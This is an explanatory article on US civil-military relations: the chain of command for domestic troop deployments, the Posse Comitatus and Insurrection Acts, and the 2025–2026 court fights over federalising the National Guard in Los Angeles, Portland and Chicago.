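# United States civil-military norms and the military's capacity to refuse unlawful domestic orders

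## The steps between a president's order and soldiers acting on it

Civil-military relations are the dealings between a country's armed forces and the civilians who govern it. In the United States, they rest on civilian control, the principle that elected and appointed civilians, not officers, decide whether and how the country uses military force. The president is commander-in-chief, Congress makes the law and approves funding, and officers carry out lawful decisions even when they think those decisions are foolish.

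The principle applies to soldiers both at home and abroad, but federal law is much stricter at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. The Insurrection Act, the main exception, lets a president use troops in specified circumstances.

An order to use troops against people inside the country is unlawful if it conflicts with the Constitution or a statute, or exceeds the authority of the person giving it. A lawful order can still damage constitutional government. Soldiers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders and to obey lawful ones, even if they are harmful. When an order's legality is disputed, often in a lawsuit still under way, nobody in the chain of command can be certain which duty applies.

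### One order, followed down the chain

Suppose several thousand protesters have occupied the main square of a state capital. The governor doesn't want federal help, but the president tells the defense secretary to have soldiers clear the square.

Military help to civilian authorities can begin with a request from those authorities or with direct authorisation by the president or the defense secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject. In the scenario considered here, nobody has made a request, so the deployment depends on the president's own authority. Under a Pentagon regulation quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2013), federal forces may control a civil disturbance only as the president authorises, normally through an executive order that directs the secretary to restore order in a specific state or locality. The regulation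 closely matches the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3025.21* (2013), the instruction that governs the department's planning for such operations and its part in them. Drafting an executive order gives lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department a chance to object before any soldier hears of the plan.

The order then goes from the president to the defense secretary, and then to the commander of a combatant command. The U.S. Code's *Armed Forces* title sets this chain of command "unless otherwise directed by the President". A combatant command is a headquarters that runs operations with forces from several services; Northern Command covers the continental United States. According to a second Congressional Research Service *Defense Primer*, the Army and the other services recruit, train and equip the troops, then supply them to the combatant commands. The Army's top general therefore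 has no place in the operational chain, even if all the soldiers deployed are from the Army.

The secretary can consult the department's general counsel, ask the president to narrow the order, or decline to pass it on. The president can respond by dismissing the secretary.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the highest-ranking officer in the country and the principal military adviser to the president and the defense secretary, but he "may not exercise military command" over any of the armed forces, under the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2023) chapter. The president may send orders through him, and he can comment on them before passing them on. He also has his own legal counsel, and the statute forbids anyone in the department to interfere with that officer's independent advice. The current chairman, General Dan Caine, has separated the question "can we do this?" from the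 question "should we do this?" *Can We Do This?* (Maurer, 2026) examines that distinction as a matter of what military leaders owe to law and to strategy. In the example of the square, the first question is whether any statute permits the operation, and the second remains even if one does.

The order then reaches the combatant commander, who can act on it. The commander answers to the president and the secretary for the mission, but unless they direct otherwise, the U.S. Code gives him wide discretion over how to employ his forces and which subordinates to use. How he uses that discretion may determine whether anyone dies. Without disobeying the order, he might hold the troops two streets back while the police negotiate, or send military police with shields instead of infantry with rifles.

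The commander also has a judge advocate, a military lawyer who advises on whether orders and operations are legal but has no veto. At a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) event, a former commander said that he wanted thorough legal advice so that he could decide for himself where to take risk, and that any resulting caution was the commander's, not the lawyer's. The advice may not be fully candid. Cohen (2025) points out that a judge advocate's advice may affect his or her own promotion, and argues that no military lawyer should have to work under that hazard. Pressure can also come from the top. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the services' senior lawyers. According to Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, the selection process gave military lawyers a smaller role and Hegseth a larger one. His picks for the Army and the Air Force came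 from the reserves, a break with tradition.

The order passes from the combatant command through a task force, a battalion and a company to a squad of about nine soldiers under a sergeant, becoming more specific along the way. "Restore order in the capital" becomes "advance to the fountain", and then perhaps "use gas" or "fire". The sergeant cannot judge whether the president had a sound legal basis for the deployment, because he has not read the executive order and the facts behind it may be wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reported that a 2025 appeals ruling that let troops into Portland relied partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. But the sergeant can see, as lawyers in Washington cannot, whether the people in front of him are throwing bottles or sitting down, and whether they have a way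 out. The legal test is based on what a soldier in his position knew or should have known. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order loses the excuse of obedience if he knew it was unlawful or if, in the words of a Vietnam-era ruling that the Deccan Herald reprinted, someone "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

### Governors, courts and Congress

Three other parties, outside the chain of command, can interfere. The governor commands the state's National Guard until the president takes it into federal service, and can refuse to lend it, protest in public or go to court. In October 2025 President Trump called up hundreds of Guard members from Illinois and Texas for duty in and around Chicago. Governor JB Pritzker objected and the state sued. A federal judge blocked the deployment within days, according to CBS News' *President Trump threatened to use the Insurrection Act in Chicago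 and Illinois*. An appeals court then let the troops stay under federal control but not deploy. The administration complained to the Supreme Court that the lower court "projects its own authority into the military chain of command". In a preliminary ruling on 23 December, the justices declined to lift the block. WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025) noted that the ruling did not set precedent.

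Litigation is usually slower than that, and California's case took far longer. Trump federalised 4,000 of the state's Guard soldiers in June 2025 during protests in Los Angeles, and a district judge quickly ruled against him. Three appeals judges suspended that ruling and let the deployment go ahead. The Los Angeles Times reported that on 23 October 2026 the same three judges held, by two votes to one, that the president had exceeded his authority. The troops had received orders to leave Los Angeles ten months earlier. A Guard sergeant who asked in the summer of 2025 whether the mission was lawful would have found that the appeals judges were allowing it for the time being.

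Soldiers can empty a square in an hour. A court that acts within days may end an occupation of the city, but it will probably be too late to affect the first night, when only the people carrying out the order can stop or soften it.

Congress is slower still, since holding hearings, cutting off money or changing the statutes takes weeks at best. It does more through the limits it has already written into law, which the judges in the California case enforced. A member of the Joint Chiefs may also make recommendations directly to Congress after first informing the defense secretary.

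### The two oaths

Officers and enlisted troops both swear to support and defend the Constitution "against all enemies, foreign and domestic" and to bear it true faith and allegiance, but the rest of their oaths differ.

The officer's oath, set out in the U.S. Code's *Oath of office* (2024) section, includes a promise to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office" and does not mention the president. Apart from the president, everyone elected or appointed to an office in the civil service or uniformed services takes the same oath, including the secretary of defense.

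Enlisted soldiers promise to obey the orders of the president and of the officers over them, but the promise is qualified by the phrase "according to regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice", which is the criminal law of the armed forces. According to the notes to the enlistment section in the U.S. Code's *Armed Forces* title, recruits used to swear allegiance to the United States and faithful service against its enemies, and Congress added the Constitution to the oath only in 1962.

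The officer's oath, unlike the enlisted one, contains no promise to obey the president, but an officer who disobeys a lawful order still commits an offence under the same code as a private does. The enlisted promise is itself limited to obedience within the law. The officer swears to perform the duties of his office, which include obeying lawful orders, giving honest advice and answering for what his troops do. Neither oath tells soldiers what to do if they cannot tell whether an order is lawful.

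### What an officer can do short of refusing

Refusal means open non-compliance, and it is the last of several options for someone who doubts an order. The mildest is private advice. Civilian control allows an adviser to argue in private and then carry out the lawful decision. Two former officers who teach military ethics recounted in The Conversation that senior civilian and military officials reportedly resisted President Trump's wish to involve active-duty troops further in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

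If the chairman of the Joint Chiefs advises the president that clearing the square is sound but the chief of the National Guard Bureau thinks it is reckless, the chief can submit a dissent, and the U.S. Code requires the chairman to present it alongside his own advice.

An officer unsure whether an order is lawful can ask for a legal review. In November 2025, after six Democratic lawmakers released a video urging troops to disobey illegal orders, General Caine asked his legal counsel, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, how a commander should decide whether an order was lawful and what to do if it was not. Widmar reportedly said that a commander should consult a legal adviser when in doubt and leave if the order proved unlawful. CNN reported the exchange from unnamed sources, and Raw Story relayed it. Critics objected to the advice to leave. A former senior defense official, quoted by CNN and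 then by The Daily Beast, said that an officer has every right to call an order wrong and should not be expected to walk away in silence. The criticism has force, because a commander who leaves without giving a reason may be replaced by someone who doesn't know about the objection.

Delay is harder to classify. A general ordered to clear a square is doing his job if he asks for the order in writing, with rules on the use of force, before he moves troops. If he keeps asking after he has the answers, he is refusing without admitting it, and his civilian superiors cannot overrule a decision he hasn't announced.

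Some officers address the force as a whole. On 2 June 2020 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent a memo to all the services reminding troops of their oath to the Constitution. The memo did not countermand any order, but it was clearly a response to President Trump's threat the day before to deploy the military to stop unrest in US cities.

Resignation comes last, and it is easier for civilians than for troops. Scribner's (2026) *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* reported that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, the service's civilian head, resigned on 31 August 2026. El Cronista's *The 'Pentagon purge' explained* attributed his departure to months of friction with Hegseth, so it is not an example of resigning over an unlawful order. The ethicists in The Conversation pointed out that service members cannot simply resign because they disagree,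 and that they risk demotion and jail if they disobey an order that turns out to be lawful.

### Why both failures matter

A military that carries out every order is a danger to the people it protects. The American founders worried about this more than about a disobedient army. James Madison feared that those in power would use soldiers to oppress citizens, and John Adams and Thomas Jefferson feared troops loyal to a leader rather than to a form of government. If everyone from the secretary of defense down to the soldiers obeys automatically, only the president's respect for the law protects the protesters until a court acts.

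The opposite failure is a military that chooses which civilian decisions to accept. Although it might choose well for years, voters cannot remove a general, and a president who has to bargain with officers over lawful orders no longer controls the force that voters elected him to command. Officers are most tempted to resist when an order is lawful but distasteful. In 2019 Trump intervened to stop a Navy commander, Collin Green, from expelling Edward Gallagher from the SEALs, the Navy's special operations force. War on the Rocks' *Guardians or Guardrails?* said there was ample reason for professional unease but called the president's legal footing "rock solid". An officer may argue against such a decision but may not overrule it.

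Even restating these principles can look partisan. In September 2022 a group of former defense secretaries and former chairmen published an open letter on civilian control, *To Support and Defend* (2022), in War on the Rocks. The signers included every living former secretary whom the Senate had confirmed under Clinton, George W. Bush, Obama or Trump, and CNAS's *Let’s Stop Being Cavalier about Civilian Control of the Military* (2022) called it the first collective statement of its kind from such a distinguished group. The National Defense University put the letter into its course reader for new generals. Dunlap (2023), in a critical reply, wrote that although the letter never names Trump, it suggests criticisms that some of its signers had already made of him. An actual refusal in a city square would draw a far angrier response than this letter of general principles did.

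The ethicists in The Conversation accepted that risk and still thought refusal could sometimes serve the purpose of civilian control, because the framers meant the military to belong to the people, not the president. They also conceded that one soldier's worry about the Constitution cannot settle whether to refuse, since that judgment usually belongs to those higher up. But the president can remove the people higher up. CBS News' *Hegseth fires Pentagon's top military planner* reported that nearly two dozen generals, admirals and other defense leaders had left under Hegseth by late October 2026, some of them fired, and almost all without public explanation. El Cronista listed disagreement over the use of troops on American streets among the reported causes, which the Pentagon has not confirmed.

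A president can replace a reluctant general in a day, but it is harder to replace several hundred reluctant soldiers unless contractors or machines can do their work. Statutes and court orders do not depend on any one soldier's conscience, but they take time to work and need people in the chain of command to comply with them. The central question is therefore how much the check on unlawful orders depends on individual judgment, such as a lawyer's candour, a general's willingness to object and a sergeant's ability to recognise an order he must not obey.

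## When the law allows troops to be used at home

Soldiers have a duty to refuse only unlawful orders, so the scope of that duty depends on what a president may lawfully order. At home, that depends mostly on the wording of the Posse Comitatus Act and the Insurrection Act, which Congress wrote mainly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

### The Posse Comitatus Act

The U.S. Code makes it a crime to willfully use "any part of" the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws", except in cases "expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress". A posse comitatus is the group of people whom a sheriff or marshal can summon to help enforce the law. Violators face a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

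Congress passed the Act in June 1878. Until then, federal marshals could call soldiers into a posse, and after the Civil War federal troops in the South had protected freed slaves and their right to vote. White southerners' anger at those troops motivated the Act. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Don’t Fear the Insurrection Act*, which defends broad presidential power, concludes from this history that Congress probably never meant to stop the president himself from using the military to enforce the law. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Act's words "or otherwise". The Supreme Court, in its ruling on the Chicago deployment, quoted in The Contrarian's *Will the Supreme Court Allow Trump to Use the Insurrection Act?*, also assumed that a president needs statutory or constitutional authority before regular troops may execute the laws.

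The Act originally named only the Army, and later the Air Force as well. The Pentagon applied the same ban to the Navy and Marines through its own rules, and Congress added them to the Act, along with the Space Force, in 2021. According to an Oregon Legislature paper, a separate statute requires the defense secretary to bar service members from directly participating in searches, seizures and arrests unless another law permits it. The ban does not cover the Coast Guard because Congress has given it police powers.

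The Act does not define "execute the laws". The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* sets out three tests that courts have used, mostly in cases about soldiers helping the police. Troops break the Act if the police make "direct active use" of military investigators, if military help "pervades the activities" of the civilian officials, or if soldiers subject citizens to power that is "regulatory, prescriptive, or compulsory in nature". A platoon that runs a checkpoint and detains drivers exercises compulsory power. But the Act allows work with a military purpose, so soldiers guarding their own base can stop an intruder at the gate.

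Prosecutors have rarely brought charges under the Act. The Congressional Research Service knew of only a handful of cases, and found that compliance usually comes from the military's own restraint. Courts have occasionally thrown out evidence or charges, or allowed a civil suit, and in 2025 a federal judge tried California's claim that troops in Los Angeles had broken the Act. But the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute, answers to the president who gave the order. In practice, the ban works because military lawyers know the legal tests and commanders follow their advice.

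### Gaps in the ban

Congress has written many exceptions, and the Insurrection Act is just one of them (Selin, *The Insurrection Act is one of at least 26 legal loopholes*). Many are narrow. For example, the military may share information and equipment with the police and support operations against drug smuggling.

The Act does not cover National Guard members while a governor commands them. This includes state active duty, when the state runs and pays for the mission, and Title 32 duty, when the federal government pays but the governor keeps command. If the president federalises a unit, ordering its soldiers to make an arrest they could have made the day before would be a crime unless an exception applies.

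Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president commands its National Guard. The Justice Department has long maintained that the District's Guard can help police the city without violating the Posse Comitatus Act. The Insurrection Act does not clearly cover the District. It refers to unrest in a "State", a term that the U.S. Code extends to Guam and the Virgin Islands without mentioning the District. In April 1968, President Johnson nonetheless issued a proclamation ordering rioters in the Washington area to disperse.

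Presidents have also claimed a power, which no statute grants, to use troops to protect federal property, staff and agency functions. At a Brookings event on deployments after the Chicago ruling, panelists said that the Trump administration had stretched the idea of a federal "function" well beyond its established meaning. Few people would object to soldiers guarding a federal courthouse, but if every immigration arrest is a function that troops may protect, they can accompany agents into any neighbourhood, and the Posse Comitatus Act's ban on using troops for law enforcement prohibits little. The panelists noted that any such theory has to contend with the Act, though they also discussed whether the Act itself might be open to constitutional challenge.

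### The Insurrection Act, trigger by trigger

The Insurrection Act has four triggers, spread over three sections of the U.S. Code.

Section 251 covers an insurrection against a state's government. The state legislature, or the governor if the legislature cannot meet, must first ask for help. The president may then send federal troops and call up militia from other states in the number requested. Today the militia is mainly the National Guard.

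Under section 252, the president may act without a request from the state when he "considers" that unlawful obstructions, combinations, assemblages or rebellion make it "impracticable to enforce the laws of the United States" there through ordinary court proceedings. Because the section covers only obstacles to enforcing federal law, street crime, which is mostly a matter for state law, would not normally qualify.

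Congress passed what is now section 253 in 1871 to protect Black southerners from the Ku Klux Klan. It applies to "any insurrection, domestic violence, unlawful combination, or conspiracy" that has either of two effects. The first, in section 253(1), is to deprive some of the people of a constitutional right that the state's authorities cannot or will not protect. The state's refusal to act is part of what makes the deployment lawful, so requiring the governor's consent would make no sense.

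Section 253(2) is the broadest trigger. It applies whenever unrest "opposes or obstructs the execution" of federal law or interferes with justice under it. It sets no minimum level of violence and does not require the courts or police to have failed first. Bloomberg Opinion's *Congress must place more controls on Insurrection Act* (2026) observed that the Act's triggers could in theory let a president send the 82nd Airborne Division against two people impeding deportations.

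Whichever trigger he uses, the president must issue a proclamation under section 254 ordering the insurgents to disperse and go home "within a limited time", which the section does not define. The proclamation warns people in the street and gives soldiers a public document that names the place and the unrest.

The original 1792 law set tighter limits on using troops to enforce federal law against resistance. A federal judge had to notify the president that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals, the president had to issue the proclamation before sending troops, and the power had a time limit. Congress dropped the judge's role when it renewed the law in 1795. Steve Vladeck, a law professor quoted in the Star Tribune's *What Is the Insurrection Act of 1807?*, said that the repeal of the early safeguards left it "somewhat unclear how an abuse of the statute could be reined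 in". In 2006 Congress widened section 253 to cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks, and required the president to notify Congress when he used it. Two years later Congress restored the old wording, which removed the duty to notify.

No president has invoked the Insurrection Act since the Los Angeles riots of 1992. Trump threatened to do so in January 2026 over protests in Minneapolis, and according to the Brennan Center's *The Insurrection Act, Explained*, he refused to rule it out before that year's midterm elections. Lawfare warned that he might send troops to polling stations. Six days after the vote, legal scholars were still discussing an invocation as a possibility. Congress had not changed the Act's broadest triggers by the autumn either. Section 253 has its 2008 wording in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a copy of the statutes updated on 22 September 2026.

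### Who decides whether there is an emergency

The leading case is about Jacob Mott, a private in the New York militia who refused a call-up in 1814, during the war with Britain. A court-martial fined him 96 dollars, a deputy marshal named Martin seized his property to cover the fine, and Mott sued to get it back. He argued, among many other things, that Martin had never alleged that there was an invasion or an imminent danger of one, as the militia statute required.

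The Supreme Court ruled against Mott in 1827. Justice Joseph Story's opinion, reprinted in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Martin v. Mott, 1827*, held that the president alone decides whether an emergency exists and that his decision is "conclusive upon all other persons". Story reasoned that an invader might succeed while soldiers were "pausing to consider whether they ought to obey", and that the president's evidence might be secret. If every militiaman could contest the call-up, those who obeyed it could also face lawsuits in which they had to prove that the danger was real. Story saw elections and Congress as the remedy for a president who abused the power.

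When California sued in 2025 over the president's use of its National Guard, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, relied on *Martin v. Mott* (1827). That case had treated the president's decision to call out the militia in the War of 1812 as conclusive on "all other persons". The Ninth Circuit held that judges should ask only whether the president had made a colourable (plausible) assessment of the facts and the law, in good faith and "within a 'range of honest judgment'". The law professors Braver and Dehn (2025) reply in *Deference Due?* that "all other persons" meant everyone in the military chain of command, not the courts. They also point out that British troops had invaded, that Congress had declared war, and that *Mott* was decided half a century before the Posse Comitatus Act.

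The opinion partly supports them, because Story was comparing the president's judgment with that of officers and militiamen. But in a passage about courts, he also objected to letting a jury decide whether the emergency existed, since the legality of the president's orders would then depend on the jury's findings.

Neither reading lets a soldier refuse to report because he finds the president's reasons unconvincing, though judges may examine those reasons if Braver and Dehn are right. *Mott* leaves open what a soldier may refuse to do once he has reported, because nobody had ordered Jacob Mott to hurt anyone.

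### Braver's case for deference on one trigger only

Joshua Braver, one of the two professors, has since applied the argument to the Insurrection Act. His Emory Law Journal article, *Deference Due?* (2026), bases its argument on where the Act uses the word "considers". Section 252 applies whenever the president "considers" that ordinary court proceedings cannot enforce federal law. The other three triggers require an actual insurrection, or unrest that actually has the stated effects. Sections 251 and 253 use the word only for the president's choice of which forces or measures are necessary. Braver therefore concludes that section 252 is the only section under which courts owe the president broad deference on whether the facts satisfy a trigger.

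Braver argues that the history supports the same conclusion. By his account, Congress rejected deferential language in 1792. In 1861 it added the forerunner of "considers" to the trigger about court proceedings, to settle a controversy over whether Lincoln could use force against the seceding states. Ten years later, it left such wording out when it wrote what is now section 253. In a post of 9 November 2026, *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History*, Braver accused the Ninth Circuit of getting this history backwards when it adopted a "highly deferential" standard in the California case.

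His argument from the structure of the Act is also strong. Section 251 requires a state to ask for help, and section 252 assumes that some court process has failed. A president can use section 253 without anyone outside the executive acting first, so later court review may be the only check. Executive Functions' *Martin v. Mott Enters the Stage*, which is less inclined to set *Mott* aside, likewise notes that the 1861 wording expressly gave presidents a power of interpretation.

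*Mott* is the weak point in Braver's argument. The statute in that case applied "whenever the United States shall be invaded" and mentioned the president's judgment only on how many men to call, "as he may judge necessary". By Braver's method, the court should have reviewed whether there was an invasion or a danger of one, yet Story treated the president's decision as final. The Congress of 1871 may have thought that *Mott* already gave presidents this deference and that it had no need to spell it out. Braver can answer that *Mott* bound only soldiers, but then his reading of the Insurrection Act depends on a contested reading of a different case. The Act's wording supports his view more than the precedents do, and the appeals courts have so far favoured deference to the president on a related statute.

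Winning the argument might also change less than it seems to, because a president facing protests against federal agents could cite section 252 and take the deference that Braver concedes. Even there, Braver would require an injunction, warrant or similar process to enforce, unless the courts have collapsed altogether, and resistance that makes enforcement impracticable, not just difficult (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act*, 2026). Deference also does not guarantee that the president wins, since the Ninth Circuit applied its "highly deferential" standard in October 2026 and still ruled against him.

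What the Insurrection Act's triggers mean is a separate question from how far courts should trust the president's account of the facts. If section 253(2) covers any obstruction of any federal law, even a judge who gave the president no deference might have to uphold a deployment against a sit-in. Braver and Desai (2026) argue in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* that the drafting history substantially limits the president's authority.

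### Proposals for reform, and the case for discretion

In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, warned that the Insurrection Act rests on "vague triggers" and gives Congress no role (Reason, 2026). Most reformers want to make deployment a last resort, replace archaic terms such as "combinations", and have the president consult state officials and explain the decision to Congress. S. 2070, a Senate bill, would replace all five sections of the Act. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide limited authority to use the Armed Forces*, it would make it official policy to deploy troops only as a last resort. A veto-proof majority was unlikely, according to Bloomberg Opinion.

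A time limit may matter more than any definition, because it works even if courts defer completely. Proposals in Executive Functions' *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act* would end a deployment after no more than 30 days unless Congress renewed it in a fast-track vote. They deliberately omit a judicial review clause, on the grounds that courts can already hear discrete issues and detainees can always challenge their detention through habeas corpus. That omission matters little if Braver is right about how much courts could review, but if the Ninth Circuit is right, the president could have a month with hardly any supervision.

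Maurer (2025) starts from the officer's position and argues for a statutory "safe harbor" that would check the president's discretion and give the military guidance and protocols to follow, making confrontations over domestic orders rarer or less severe. This would help a commander more than a narrower trigger alone, because he could more easily check whether someone had followed the protocol than judge whether a "conspiracy" existed.

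One argument for giving the president wide discretion is speed, since consultation can give armed groups time to organise. Another is that governors may resist enforcement of the law. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock to enforce a court's school desegregation order against the wishes of Arkansas's governor, who could have blocked the deployment if the law had required state consent. But people were openly obstructing the court order, so a much narrower statute would also have allowed the deployment. The example supports a power to override governors, but it does little to justify vague conditions for using troops or deployments without an end date.

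For now, the main restraint on the Insurrection Act's broad wording comes from inside the executive branch. In a 1964 memo, the Justice Department interpreted the Act more narrowly than its text requires, and any administration can revise that interpretation.

### Two orders

Suppose a president orders an infantry battalion to patrol a large city's subway and arrest robbers, although the police are at work, the courts are open and nobody has asked for federal help. The order is unlawful. Arrest is compulsory power, so the Posse Comitatus Act bars troops from making arrests unless an exception applies, and none does. Section 251 doesn't apply because there is no insurrection and no request for help. Sections 252 and 253(2) don't apply because robbery on a subway is ordinarily a state crime, and section 253(1) doesn't apply because the state is protecting its people's rights.

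Suppose a federal judge orders a town to let a religious minority reopen its place of worship. An armed crowd blocks the door and drives off the marshals, and the sheriff and governor refuse to step in. The president issues a proclamation, but the crowd stays, so soldiers clear the entrance and arrest those who resist. Sections 252 and 253 both apply here, and the soldiers may make the arrests even if the governor objects.

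The law may or may not allow troops in the occupied square in the state capital, depending on what the protesters block. If they are blocking only a city street, no trigger plainly applies. If their tents also block the door of a federal courthouse, the president can argue that they impede the course of justice, and lawyers will disagree about whether that is enough. The sergeant may not be able to tell from the tents whether the deployment is lawful.

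Once a president has validly invoked the Insurrection Act, soldiers have what POGO, a government watchdog group, calls "legal permission to engage in civil law enforcement". An order to patrol or make arrests that would have been unlawful before the invocation can now be lawful, and a soldier who refuses it then commits an offence, even if he rightly thinks the deployment is bad for the country. He still has to refuse an order that is unlawful for some other reason, such as one to shoot people who threaten nobody. But whenever Congress or a deferential court widens the conditions for invoking the Act, more harmful deployments become lawful, and soldiers may object to them but have to obey.

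## Governors' control of the National Guard

President Trump sent soldiers into several cities in 2025 without invoking the Insurrection Act. Most of the soldiers belonged to the National Guard, the part-time force that each state maintains. Some governors lent him their troops. Where governors refused, he federalised the troops under another statute, 10 U.S.C. 12406. A governor's power over such a deployment depends on the soldiers' legal status.

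| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | State | No |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Title 10 (federalised) | President | Federal government | Yes |

Title 32 is the most useful status for a president with friendly governors. Tennessee judge Patricia Moskal explained in the Davidson County Chancery Court's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Injunction* (2025) that Guard members in this status can support missions "at the request of the President or the Secretary of Defense" while their governor keeps command. The president can request soldiers for a mission he has chosen, but the governor can refuse.

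### Perpich and the missing veto

A governor has much less say over federal duty under Title 10. Since 1933, everyone who joins a state's Guard has also joined a federal reserve force, the National Guard of the United States. Members leave state service when the president orders them to federal duty and return to it afterwards. In 1952 Congress allowed such orders without a national emergency, but only if the governor consented.

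In the 1980s some governors refused to let their Guard troops train in Central America. Congress responded in 1986 by barring governors from withholding consent to duty abroad over its location, purpose, type or schedule. Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). The Constitution leaves the training of the militia to the states, but the justices held that Guard members on federal duty serve in the national army, which Congress may raise and train without any governor's consent. The governors' power to withhold consent existed only because Congress had granted it. The government accepted that a governor could still use that power if a training mission would leave the state unable to handle a local emergency.

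*Perpich* was about training abroad. A president who calls up the Guard to deal with unrest at home relies on a different power, Congress's constitutional power to call out the militia to enforce federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. Congress has delegated some of that power to the president, with conditions. A governor can't veto these call-ups either, but can ask a court to hold the president to the conditions.

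### Section 12406, clause by clause

Section 12406 allows a president to federalise Guard members in three situations. The first is an invasion by a foreign nation, or the danger of one. Reason reported that all parties in the California case agreed there was no such invasion or danger.

The second is "a rebellion or danger of a rebellion" against the authority of the federal government. The statute does not define rebellion, so the provision's scope depends heavily on whether the word covers a violent protest or only an organised uprising.

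The third condition applies when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to enforce federal law. Both "unable" and "regular forces" proved contentious. If "unable" means enforcement has become harder, a blocked driveway at an immigration office might be enough. If it means enforcement has failed, hardly any protest would qualify.

The section also requires the president to issue his orders "through the governors". In June 2025 the Pentagon sent its order to the general who heads California's Guard, without involving Governor Gavin Newsom. In *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit concluded that this probably met the requirement, because under state law that general issues orders in the governor's name. The court added that the requirement does not let a governor block the call-up.

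### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

Those judges, Mark Bennett, Eric Miller and Jennifer Sung, were deciding whether the Los Angeles deployment could continue during the appeal. They rejected the government's claim that courts could not review the president's decision, but they reviewed it so deferentially that he still won. They found that protesters had interfered with federal officers and that this probably satisfied the third clause, and they did not decide whether there was a rebellion.

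In the autumn, Trump federalised 200 members of Oregon's Guard for duty in Portland. Karin Immergut, a district judge he had appointed, blocked the deployment. On 20 October, in *Oregon v. Trump* (2025), a different Ninth Circuit panel relied on the Los Angeles ruling to suspend her order. Judge Susan Graber dissented. Two days later the full court declined to reconsider the Los Angeles ruling. Judge Jay Bybee then urged his colleagues to rehear the Portland case, writing, as the Los Angeles Times reported, that there was "no greater threat to the sovereignty of the states" than federal control of their domestic affairs. On 7 November Immergut barred the deployment permanently. She found that violent protests in June had quickly died down, and that the president had no lawful basis for the call-up even with great deference to his judgment.

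Judges in Chicago had reached the same result a month earlier. District Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on 9 October. She compared the Department of Homeland Security's account of a violent city with the assessments of local police and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025), called the department's perceptions "simply unreliable". A week later the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, left most of her order in place. Its judges also deferred to the president and assumed he needed to show only a substantial obstacle to enforcement, but they found too little evidence of one.

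The courts disagreed mainly about how closely to examine the president's evidence, and less about the legal test. Because the same test produced opposite answers in Portland within three weeks, it gives little guidance to a military lawyer who has to advise a commander while the litigation continues.

### What "regular forces" means

The government appealed to the Supreme Court, where the case depended on an argument that Illinois had not raised in the lower courts. Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, argued in a friend-of-the-court brief that "regular forces" means the full-time military. The government said it means civilian law enforcement officers, such as immigration agents.

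On 23 December 2025 the Court ruled against Trump in *Trump v. Illinois*. Five justices adopted Lederman's reading and, as Howe explains in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to deploy National Guard in Illinois*, concluded from it that a president can be "unable" to enforce the law with the Army only if he may legally use the Army for that purpose. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids him to do so without express authority. Before he takes the Guard under the third clause, he must therefore identify a law that lets regular troops do the job, and then show that even they cannot do it.

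The government had identified no such law. It claimed that the president has inherent power to protect federal staff and property. But it has long maintained that using troops for such protection is not "executing the laws" and so does not violate the Posse Comitatus Act. The majority answered that if protection is not executing the laws under that Act, it is hard to see how it could be under section 12406.

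On this reading the third clause has little practical use. The obvious authority for deploying regular troops is the Insurrection Act, which also lets the president call up the Guard without section 12406. The government objected that the country has traditionally preferred to put down disturbances with the militia rather than the standing army. Illinois replied that Congress uses "regular" elsewhere to distinguish full-time soldiers from reserves like the Guard. The wording favours Illinois, but the result is odd because it makes local part-time soldiers harder to use than the Army. Goldsmith (2025), in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*, called the analysis debatable and was unsure of the right answer.

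Justice Brett Kavanaugh accepted the majority's reading of "regular forces" but would have ruled only on the ground that Trump had never determined that the military was unable to enforce the law in Illinois. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the majority had relied on an argument the challengers had not made in the lower courts and had never explained why the president's power to protect federal officers was not enough. Justice Neil Gorsuch would also have let the deployment proceed, based on the arguments the parties had originally made. He left open when, if ever, the Constitution allows the professional military to enforce the law at home.

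### How much the order settled

The Supreme Court issued its three-page order without hearing oral argument. It decided only that Perry's temporary order should stay in force during the lawsuit, and it qualified its main conclusions with "likely". Lonsdorf (2025), in *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission*, said on NPR that the ruling applied only to Illinois. But Goldsmith thought that lower courts had to follow it and that it should therefore end the call-ups in California and Oregon too.

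Events soon supported Goldsmith's view. The Ninth Circuit asked the government why the Los Angeles deployment should continue after the Illinois order, and the government withdrew its request, according to Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026). On 31 December, Newsom regained command of the roughly 300 soldiers who were still under federal control. Trump announced that he was removing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, but said federal forces might return "in a much different and stronger form".

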